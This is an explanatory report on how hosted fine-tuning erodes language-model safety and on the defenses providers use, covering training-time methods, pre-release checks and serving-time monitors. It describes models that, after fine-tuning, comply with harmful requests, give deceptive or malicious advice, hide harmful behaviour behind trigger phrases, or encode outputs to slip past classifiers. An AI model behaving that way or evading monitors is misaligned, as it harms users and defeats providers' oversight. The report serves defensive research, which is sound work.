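# Keeping fine-tuned models safe in training or monitoring what they output

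## How hosted fine-tuning works and where a provider can intervene

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Providers such as OpenAI and Microsoft keep the weights of many models on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive responses. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training of a hosted model on a customer's data. An insurer, for example, might pay for a model that sorts claims letters the way its staff do.

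Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce these refusals, and researchers have found that it can weaken or remove the refusals even when nobody intends it, which is called safety erosion. A provider can adjust the fine-tuning process so that the model itself stays safe, or it can accept the loss of refusals and use classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs.

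### From upload to use

OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) publish the steps of a fine-tuning job. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve jobs on January 6, 2027, while in April Microsoft was still adding regions where customers can train. The insurer's job would go roughly as follows.

**Upload.** The insurer prepares a file with one example per line. Each example pairs a prompt (a claims letter) with the response the insurer wants (a category and a reason). OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The insurer also picks a model and a training method. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists three more settings the insurer can change: the number of epochs (complete passes through the file), the batch size (how many examples go into one update of the weights) and a multiplier for the learning rate,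 which controls how far each update moves the weights.

The provider can read every line of the file at this point, but it has to infer the customer's purpose. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. If the scan finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a similar screen that runs when the customer starts a job. The failure message helps an honest customer clean up a file, but it also gives a dishonest one a hint about what to disguise. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails this way, so trying again costs little.

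**Training.** The customer chooses the data and some settings, but the provider runs the job on its own machines and can change the training code and the starting weights. Before any customer uses the model, the provider can make it more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. During the job, it can mix refusal examples into the customer's data or reduce the influence of examples that look harmful. Afterward, it can edit the weights to restore safety behavior lost in fine-tuning. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods by these same stages, and all of them are training-time defenses. The provider can also measure how strongly each example affects the weights, which it can't learn just by reading the data file.

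**Testing.** Once training ends, the provider can test the model before any user reaches it. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. If more test cases fail in a category than its threshold allows, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and scores the replies against limits that customers cannot change. The data scan and the model test are both pre-release checks, which the provider uses to decide whether the model may go into service.

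The provider now holds the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) relies on access to all three, since a checker can ask both models the same question and compare the answers. The comparison depends on which questions the checker chooses, because a model may behave well on every prompt in a standard test and badly on a prompt that only the person who fine-tuned it knows.

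The provider may also have more than one model to test. OpenAI and Microsoft save checkpoints, which are working copies of the model from different points in training, and customers can deploy them. When a customer pauses a reinforcement job, OpenAI runs its normal safety screening on the resulting snapshot before releasing it. Customers can also start another job from a fine-tuned model. If each of three successive jobs makes the model slightly less safe, comparing the third model with the second will miss most of the decline, so the provider needs to compare the third model with the original one it supplied.

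**Serving.** The insurer now calls the model by its ID, through the same API as any other hosted model. The provider can see each request and response, as well as the model's internal states, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A serving-time monitor is any system that inspects requests, responses or internal states while the model is in use. An output classifier is a separate model that scores the response for harm, and an activation probe is a small classifier that takes the internal states as input. When content filtering is on, Microsoft screens prompts and outputs in real time for models that it hosts through a serverless API.

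*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monitors by whether the customer's training has affected them. A trusted monitor uses an unmodified model to inspect the fine-tuned model's inputs or outputs. An untrusted monitor uses the fine-tuned model to judge its own inputs or outputs, and a malicious customer can choose training data that makes its judgments unreliable. An activation probe falls between the two, because the provider trains the probe but the customer's fine-tuning has changed the activations it reads.

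### What training changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the responses in the customer's file. The training software breaks each response into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up the probability that the model gives to each correct token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss for one example is

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L),

where p₁ is the probability of the first correct token and L is the number of tokens in the response. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11. Each update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss over a batch. The formula has no term for refusals. If one change to the weights improves the sorting of claims letters and also weakens a refusal, the loss registers only the improvement. A harmful example in the batch contributes to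 the update just as a harmless one does, unless the provider changes the formula.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that scores each response, rather than finished answers to imitate. For every prompt, the platform samples several responses, runs the grader on them and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The method cannot work if the model never succeeds at a task, because there is no good response to reinforce. OpenAI supports it only on o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers.

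A file of prompts may look harmless while the grader rewards harmful answers, so a provider that scans only the file would miss the problem. The provider can also examine the grader and read the responses the model generates during the job. Microsoft already shows its customers the prompts, responses and grades at each checkpoint so they can spot a job going wrong.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts which numbers training can change, and it works with either method. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

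Microsoft uses LoRA because it makes training faster and cheaper. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the effect of the customer's training in a small, separate set of weights, which the provider can inspect, scale down or detach. The model answers using the sum of both sets, so the added weights can still make it comply with requests that the original model would refuse.

### What keeping the weights makes possible

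A developer that publishes a model's weights loses nearly all of these points of control. Anyone can download the weights, train the model on any data for as long as they like, and run the result on their own hardware. The publisher never sees the training file or the finished model, and no request or response passes through its systems. Any protection must be built into the weights before release and must survive training methods that the publisher did not choose.

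A provider that keeps its weights can still intervene after a customer has trained a model. If it discovers a new attack in June, it can put a new monitor in front of a model trained in March, or withdraw that model. It can also cap the learning rate during training and keep an untouched copy of the original model for comparison. Youstra and colleagues describe the attack surface as narrower in the hosted setting than with open weights, because the attacker can only do what the API permits.

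A provider can rely on output checks only under these conditions. A classifier that screens responses gives no protection if the customer can run the model elsewhere. The advantage also shrinks when the hosted model's weights are already public. For instance, Microsoft's service offers fine-tuning of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, but a customer whose job fails a safety check there can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

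### Two kinds of customer

The insurer wants accurate sorting at a reasonable price and has no use for instructions on making explosives. If its fine-tuning job removes the model's refusals, it will probably not notice, because it never tests for them. Its data may be benign, or it may include harmful material that nobody removed, such as threats and abuse in old customer complaints. If the provider can restore the refusals without making the sorting worse, the insurer has good reason to accept the repair. The danger is that some users of the insurer's application may discover that the model now answers questions it should refuse. These users did not train the model, so they usually have to ask in ordinary language.

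A malicious customer pays for a fine-tuning job to get harmful answers from a model that would otherwise refuse. In the setting that Youstra and colleagues formalize, this customer chooses the whole dataset and the training settings, including the learning rate. The customer's main advantage over an ordinary user is control of both the training and the later requests. The customer can teach the model a private code or a trigger phrase, leave its visible behavior otherwise normal, and use the secret once the model is in service. The model may then produce an encoded output, a response whose harmful meaning is hidden in text that looks meaningless or harmless. The provider still controls the training code, the tests and any separate monitor, and need not disclose how they work.

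The two customers can therefore damage the model's weights in similar ways but require different remedies. The provider can add refusal examples to the insurer's data without the insurer trying to defeat them, but a malicious customer may design its data to overcome them. At serving time, the insurer's provider mostly has to recognize plain harmful text, while a malicious customer can keep changing the form of both question and answer until something gets past the provider's checks.

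### How to measure a check

Whether a check reads training files, finished models or live responses, the same few measures describe how well it works. Suppose that 1,010 requests reach the insurer's model, 1,000 of them harmless and 10 harmful, and that a monitor gives each request a score from 0 to 1. The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor flags a request. The true-positive rate is the share of the 10 harmful requests that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of the 1,000 harmless requests that it flags by mistake. With invented scores, three thresholds might give these results:

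| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 1,000 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 9 of 10 | 20 of 1,000 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 100 of 1,000 | 100% | 10% |

Lowering the monitor's threshold catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate work. When harm is rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most alarms false. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, the monitor flags 29 requests, 20 of which are harmless.

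AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. If the harmful request scores higher in 9,900 of them, the AUROC is 0.99. Random scoring gives 0.5.

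A monitor with a high AUROC can still fail at the false-alarm rate a provider will tolerate. A second monitor might give its ten highest scores to harmless requests and its next ten to the harmful ones. Each harmful request beats 990 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so the AUROC is again 0.99. But if the provider will tolerate only five false alarms per thousand harmless requests, this monitor catches none of the harmful requests, whereas the monitor in the table catches at least six of the ten. Egler and colleagues report detection rates at fixed false-positive rates alongside AUROC, so readers can see this difference.

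A false positive on a fine-tuning job can also deny a customer the whole model, whereas one on a response interrupts a single conversation. It is also less clear what counts as a false positive for a job. If a check flags the insurer's model because it has lost its refusals, a provider that wants to catch attackers would count this as a false alarm, since the insurer meant no harm. A provider that wants safe weights would count it as a success, since the refusals are in fact gone.

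### The two policies

Under **policy A**, the provider puts its resources into keeping the fine-tuned weights safe. It uses training-time defenses, along with pre-release checks that keep out damaging data and test whether the defenses worked. The policy succeeds if the model, with every filter switched off, still refuses what the original model refused and performs the customer's task about as well as it would have after ordinary fine-tuning.

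Under **policy B**, the provider accepts that the fine-tuned weights may be unsafe. It trains the model in the ordinary way, deploys it without requiring that it still refuse harmful requests, and puts its resources into monitors that check requests and responses while the model is in use. The provider judges success by the whole service, so the model may produce a harmful answer as long as the monitor stops it before it reaches the user.

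Let r be the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model refuses, and let t be the monitor's true-positive rate on the harmful cases that reach it. Under policy A alone, a share 1 − r of harmful requests gets a harmful answer, assuming the model complies whenever it does not refuse. Under policy B alone, with a model that refuses nothing, the share is 1 − t. For legitimate customers, policy A may make the model worse at their task or cause it to refuse harmless requests, and policy B blocks harmless traffic at the monitor's false-positive rate. The provider pays for policy A mainly per fine-tuning job and for policy B mainly per request.

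Few providers would rely on either policy alone. Microsoft, for example, scans data and tests finished models before release, and also offers content filtering on hosted models. In practice, a provider must decide where additional effort does more good. For the insurer's model, it could spend the next month's engineering time on a training method that preserves refusals, or on a classifier that catches the answers those refusals would have prevented.

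## What safety fine-tuning removes

Safety erosion can affect other safe behavior as well as refusals. It takes three forms, some easier for a provider to notice than others. The model may begin to answer harmful requests of all kinds. It may learn bad behavior from a narrow set of examples and then show it in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Or it may behave badly only when a prompt meets some condition, such as containing a phrase the customer chose.

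### Refusals weakened across the board

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied, at a cost of less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The harmful-response rate, here the share of replies given the worst grade, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With the same treatment, the rate for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 50%.

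The tuned models would explain how to build a bomb or write malware, although the researchers had not trained them on those tasks. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, infers that the training removed a guardrail and exposed behavior the models already had.

Fine-tuning on data that looked harmless also made models less safe. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model called itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent instructions. After ten epochs on these, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate rose from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools they tried had flagged the conversations. Ordinary data had a smaller effect. One epoch on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%,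 and one epoch on Dolly, a similar set, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%.

Fine-tuning also removes refusals from open models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two of these newer models on Alpaca. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on math problems, database queries and openly harmful examples. Both groups tested their models on HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' set of harmful requests.

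| Model | Fine-tuning | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |
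| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Math problems, 5 epochs | 1.5% | 7.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Database queries, 5 epochs | 1.5% | 28.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.5% | 95.5% | Zhang and colleagues |

The two groups used different automated judges and got different starting rates for the same Llama model, so only comparisons within one group's results are reliable.

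The 75.4% figure probably overstates the danger of a normal hosted job. Guo and colleagues got it by training all the weights, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a customer might well notice. LoRA, which Microsoft uses for its customers' jobs, left the refusals intact after 100 examples. But after 5,000 examples, the LoRA-tuned Llama model gave harmful answers to 44.8% of the requests, while its MMLU score fell only to 65.3%. The insurer could put that model into service without noticing anything wrong. Qwen's refusals held up much better after the same training, so a provider cannot assume that one model's figure applies to another.

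The choice of model makes little difference when the fine-tuning data is openly harmful. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026), five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters had harmful-response rates of 0.3% to 8.7% before harmful fine-tuning and about 97% after it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports high harmful-response rates in models of up to 14 billion parameters after ten harmful examples. Harmless data also affects larger models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one epoch of LoRA training on Dolly made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model substantially more harmful. These results all come from open models, so they are weak evidence about the largest models that providers host.

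A provider can usually find this form of erosion by asking for something harmful in plain words and reading the answer or running an output classifier on it. But a test in the wrong language can miss the erosion. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small open models on versions of the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training that model in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English, so an English test would have suggested that its safety had improved.

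### Harmful behavior that spreads from narrow data

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models on programming answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Secure code did not have this effect, and the same flawed code apparently did not either when the user requested it for teaching purposes. This suggests that the models learned the intent behind the answers as well as the code.

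A removed guardrail does not explain this broad misalignment well, because the user may not have asked for anything the model should refuse. A typical test question is "How do I make a quick buck?" *Follow the Gradient* cites Wang and colleagues, who found that models tuned on different bad data converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that training finds broad misalignment more easily than misalignment limited to one task, because the broad solution has a lower loss and is more stable.

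A test of only harmful requests can therefore miss emergent misalignment. The provider also has to ask harmless, open-ended questions and judge the advice in the answers. The answers are readable, but a classifier trained to spot weapon instructions may let through a confident lie or a dangerous medical tip.

Misalignment also depends on how aggressively the customer trains the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares checkpoints and finds that models master the customer's task before they become misaligned. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its previous value eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. An insurer with some bad examples in its file could avoid much of the problem by training less aggressively, but a malicious customer has no reason to do so.

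### Behavior that depends on a condition

Qi and colleagues also showed how a customer could hide the damage. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmful requests that ended with three "magic words" and were paired with harmful answers. The trained model gave harmful responses to 4.2% of test requests without the magic words, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the magic words added, the rate rose to 63.3%.

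The same thing can happen by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. Both models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a system prompt told them to write each answer inside a Python string, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. In another experiment, one in five training recipes was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none from someone bored on a road trip.

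Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair models tuned on insecure code by training them further on good conversations. After 10,000 of these, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, its rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. They then revisited the control in which users had asked for flawed code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned a class, so the earlier finding that the data was harmless depended partly on the questions asked. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

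In the accidental cases, perhaps nobody knows the condition that triggers the harmful behavior, so ordinary tests are as likely to miss it as they are to miss a malicious customer's secret phrase. The outputs are more revealing, because once someone uses the phrase, the model writes its harmful answer in plain text and an output classifier has a chance to stop it. To evade the classifier, the customer would also have to teach the model to encode its answers.

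### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation is that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which researchers found that safety training changes a model's token probabilities almost only over the first few tokens. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry" goes on to refuse, while one that opens with "Sure" continues much as it would have without safety training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to a model's tendency to continue a reply in the way it began.

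On this account, harmless data can weaken refusals by changing how responses begin. Every response in the insurer's file opens with the name of a category, so training on the file makes the model more likely to begin answering at once. If some of that change carries over to other prompts, the model may start answering where it would have started a refusal.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea on versions of Llama that they had given extra refusal training and then fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. They forced each reply to begin with a refusal phrase, without changing the weights further. In the version trained on about 10,000 extra refusal examples, the harmful-response rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%, so the model could still complete a refusal once it had started one. With only 256 extra examples, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words do not explain many of that version's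 harmful responses.

They also looked at the model's internal states just before it produced its first token. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew stronger. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin in favor of refusing. This supports their view that the model still represents a request as harmful but has lost the link from that representation to a refusal.

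Another explanation starts from the weights. A gradient is a list of numbers giving how fast a loss changes as each weight changes. Let g_task be the gradient of the loss on the customer's data and g_safety the gradient of the loss on examples of refusals. Training moves the weights by −η × g_task, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the safety loss changes by about

−η × (g_task · g_safety).

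The dot product in parentheses is negative when the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. The change in the safety loss is then positive, and the model gets worse at refusing as it gets better at the task. Zhang and colleagues measured gradients in three open models and found that the safety gradients lie within a small number of directions, while the task gradients spread over many more. The two sets were often negatively correlated. They argue that each task update pushes the model a little further out of the region where it refuses. This fits their finding that Llama's harmful-response rate on the database task rose from 28.5% after 5 epochs to 45.0% after 20.

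Guo and colleagues tried to protect a model by choosing fine-tuning examples whose gradients do not conflict, which should work if conflict is the main cause of the safety loss. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The 100 examples that resembled it least still raised Llama's rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. With a second ranking method the figures were 66.7% and 76.2%, and for one of the three starting versions of the model the selected examples did slightly more damage than random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is but is not necessary for it. Zhang and colleagues could reply that even the least conflicting examples in a real dataset may conflict somewhat, which the experiment does not rule out.

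The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns positions in the reply and the other concerns directions in the weights. Other work also suggests that safety behavior depends on a small part of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that 50 attention heads, which are components that pass information between tokens, carry safety behavior in Llama models. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding a local component for refusal in some models does not show that safety as a whole is an add-on filter. Emergent misalignment supports that caution, because a model that volunteers bad advice has changed in more than its refusals.

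### A model that neither refuses nor makes sense

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a small model on letters machine-translated into Irish. Before fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every harmful request in Irish. Afterward, it fails to refuse 15 out of 100 such requests, but 13 of those 15 replies are gibberish.

In a study by Hawkins and colleagues, native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% in any other language. Models tuned on the Irish data also showed unusual changes in how well they predicted Irish text. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B, became less likely to answer harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which the researchers saw as a possible sign that the model was breaking down.

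The insurer's model has lost trained refusals, so it meets the definition of safety erosion. It would not if the original model had never refused in Irish. Whether the loss matters depends partly on how one scores it. Hawkins and colleagues tested whether a model complied, and a garbled attempt at an answer could count as compliance. Dubiński and colleagues exclude incoherent answers from some of their tests. Qi and colleagues suggest that overtraining can lower the rate of harmful responses because it spoils the harmful answers too. Automated judges also add noise. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), one judge gave a misalignment score of 95 to a reply that described skydiving in answer to a question about an unrelated picture.

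The two usable answers are the better measure of immediate danger. The other 13 still matter because the model didn't refuse those requests either, and only its bad Irish made the answers unusable. If the insurer corrects its translations and trains again, the model may become fluent without starting to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers three open models and 23 languages, supports this concern. It claims that the models detect the harm in a request but fail to act on it. A provider should therefore record refusals and usable harmful answers separately. If the model can't answer ordinary questions in Irish either, it is broken, and the insurer will want to fix it anyway.

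### How far this applies to reinforcement fine-tuning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues ran only supervised experiments. They cite work at Anthropic that found emergent misalignment in the company's own production reinforcement learning, but a developer's training run differs greatly from a customer's fine-tuning job with a file of prompts and a grader.

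In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself. To imitate this, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that told it to answer wrongly. Under that prompt, 11.6% of its later answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement fine-tuning may therefore do less damage than supervised training for some models, though this is only indirect evidence.

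The grader is another source of risk. Developers often use a reward model, a model trained to score answers, to steer reinforcement learning. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), narrow harmful fine-tuning made Llama-based reward models prefer the harmful answer in 86.0% to 97.3% of new answer pairs, while their overall score on a standard benchmark fell by less than 5.5 points. A customer who used such a model as a grader could unknowingly reward harmful answers, but the experiment measured only the grader's preferences, not the behavior of a model trained on its scores. To learn how a reinforcement job on o4-mini affects refusals, a provider would have to measure them itself before and after the job.

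## Defenses that keep the weights safe

To keep the insurer's model refusing harmful requests, a provider can harden the model before any customer trains it, constrain the training job, or repair the weights afterward. Most of these defenses trade safety against performance on the customer's task.

### The trade-off in its simplest form

Many training-time defenses minimize a sum of two losses:

L_task + λ · L_safe

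L_task is low when the model does the customer's task well, and L_safe is low when the model behaves safely. The provider chooses λ, which sets how much safety counts. With λ = 0, the job is ordinary fine-tuning.

Suppose that a model has a single weight, θ, with L_task = (θ − 1)² and L_safe = θ². The task loss is lowest at θ = 1 and the safety loss at θ = 0. The sum is lowest where its slope is zero:

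2(θ − 1) + 2λθ = 0, so θ = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | θ | L_task | L_safe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |

Raising λ from 1 to 3 cuts the safety loss by three-quarters but more than doubles the task loss, and no value of λ brings both to zero.

Suppose the model instead has two weights, with L_task = (θ₁ − 1)² and L_safe = θ₂². Training can set θ₁ to 1 and θ₂ to 0, which makes both losses zero for any positive λ. The losses no longer conflict because they don't share a weight.

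Real models seem to lie between these cases. Zhang and colleagues found that safety gradients occupy only a few directions, though task gradients often conflict with them. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, therefore removes only the part of the task gradient that opposes the main safety direction. A single refusal example can be enough to estimate that direction. If the safety gradient points along (0, 1) and the task gradient is (3, −1), the method keeps (3, 0). The task still improves, and for a small step the safety loss doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues claim that the method preserves task performance and recovers nearly all of the original model's safety, even with harmful training data.

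They also show why a fixed λ is awkward for a provider with many customers. When they varied the balance between the two losses for Llama-3.1-8B, database query jobs worked with a fairly wide range of settings, while math jobs worked with only a narrow one. For some pairs of tasks, the good ranges barely overlapped, so a setting that works for the insurer may not work for another customer.

### Hardening the model before any job

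A provider hardens a model once and then offers the same hardened version to every customer. It does not yet know what data the customers will bring, so it rehearses the attack with harmful examples of its own. Nguyen and colleagues published a defense called Antibody in March 2026 that begins this way. Its hardening stage minimizes

L_align(θ) + λ_t · L_sharp(θ) + λ_refusal · L_refusal(θ_pert).

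L_align is the ordinary training loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals. L_sharp measures how far the loss on harmful answers could fall if the weights moved a short distance ρ:

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − the lowest L_harm within distance ρ of θ.

An attacker's fine-tuning job lowers L_harm one step at a time. When L_sharp is small, L_harm is nearly flat around the model's current weights, so harmful examples produce small gradients and each step lowers L_harm only a little. The provider estimates L_sharp by taking one trial step in the direction that lowers L_harm fastest. The multiplier λ_t changes during training: it is zero when refusal training is already flattening the loss enough, and otherwise just large enough to keep flattening it.

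L_refusal prepares the model for an attacker who makes progress anyway. The provider shifts the weights one harmful step, to θ_pert, and trains the model so that even the shifted version gives a generic refusal.

Earlier methods use parts of the same idea. Booster penalizes the same drop in harmful loss, with a constant multiplier. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal states during safety training, so that the model learns to refuse even when later fine-tuning shifts those states. In September 2026, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined the two. Each step of their hybrid uses the gradient

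g_final = g_safe + λ(g_harm − g̃_harm),

where g_safe comes from refusal examples with disturbed internal states, g_harm is the gradient on harmful examples, and g̃_harm is that gradient after a trial step. A large difference between the last two means that harmful training would make fast progress, and the added term moves the weights away from such places.

Hardening alone can lose its effect as a fine-tuning job gets longer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a Booster-hardened Llama-2-7B on math problems, with harmful examples making up 20% of the data. After a job with 500 examples, the model gave harmful responses to 1.6% of test prompts. With 1,000 examples the rate was 9.1%, and with 2,500 it was 44.5%. The provider hardens the model without knowing how much data a customer will use, and a customer with a large file may undo the protection by training on it.

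### Constraining the job

During the job, the provider can keep correcting the model as the customer's training moves it.

One approach is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. SafeTune, an early version, minimizes

α · (loss on refusal examples) + (1 − α) · (loss on the customer's examples).

Lisa alternates between safety data and the user's fine-tuning data every few steps, and penalizes moving the weights far from where they were at the last switch. DeepAlign puts the first few tokens of a harmful answer before each refusal, so the model learns to refuse even after it has started to comply. This addresses the weakness of safety training that affects only the opening words. BackdoorAlign adds a secret phrase to the refusal examples, and the provider adds the same phrase to every prompt when serving the model, so the defense works only while the provider handles the requests.

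Zhang and colleagues tested all four on 100 harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave harmful responses to 1.5% of test requests beforehand, gave these rates:

| Defense | After 5 epochs | After 10 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| SafeTune | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
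| DeepAlign | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

Every defense helped but weakened with more training, including with harmless data. On the database queries, DeepAlign held the rate to 10.8% after 5 epochs, but the rate reached 25.0% after 20. Microsoft lets customers choose the number of epochs, so a provider relying on these defenses would have to limit that choice or add more protection to longer jobs.

Another approach is to penalize movement away from the safe model. Goel and colleagues proposed a version called adaptive regularization in February 2026, in which the penalty grows when the data looks dangerous. For each batch, the training code minimizes

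α_t · L_NLL + β_t · L_KL.

L_NLL is the usual fine-tuning loss. L_KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. For one position in a response, the code multiplies each possible token's original probability by the logarithm of the ratio between its original and new probabilities, then adds up the results. Suppose the original model begins a reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If the fine-tuned model begins with each half the time, the penalty is about 0.37. If it reverses the original odds, the penalty is about 1.76.

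A separate component, the critic, gives each batch a risk score s_t from 0 to 1. The score sets the two multipliers:

β_t = 0.1 + 0.8 · s_t

α_t = 1 − β_t

A batch that scores 0 gets a penalty weight of 0.1, and one that scores 1 gets 0.9. In the one-weight example, where λ corresponds to β_t divided by α_t, θ would be 0.9 for the first batch and 0.1 for the second. The model can therefore learn from data that looks harmless, but it stays close to the original when the data looks harmful.

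Goel and colleagues tried two critics. One is an activation probe applied to the original model just after it has processed a prompt, so the customer's training cannot change the probe's readings. The other is a language model, gpt-oss-20b, which grades responses from 1 to 5 for harm. This model can catch subtler violations but makes training slower.

The provider can also reduce the influence of individual examples, which is what Antibody does in its second stage. For each example in a batch, the training code compares the probability of the customer's response with that of a generic refusal:

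r = log(probability of the customer's response / probability of a refusal).

It then gives the example a weight of e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the batch. Suppose a batch holds two claims letters with scores of 2 and a bomb recipe with a score of −1. Ordinary training gives each a weight of one-third, while Antibody gives each letter about 49% and the recipe about 2%. The code recalculates the weights at every step, and as the model learns to sort letters, their scores rise and the gap usually widens.

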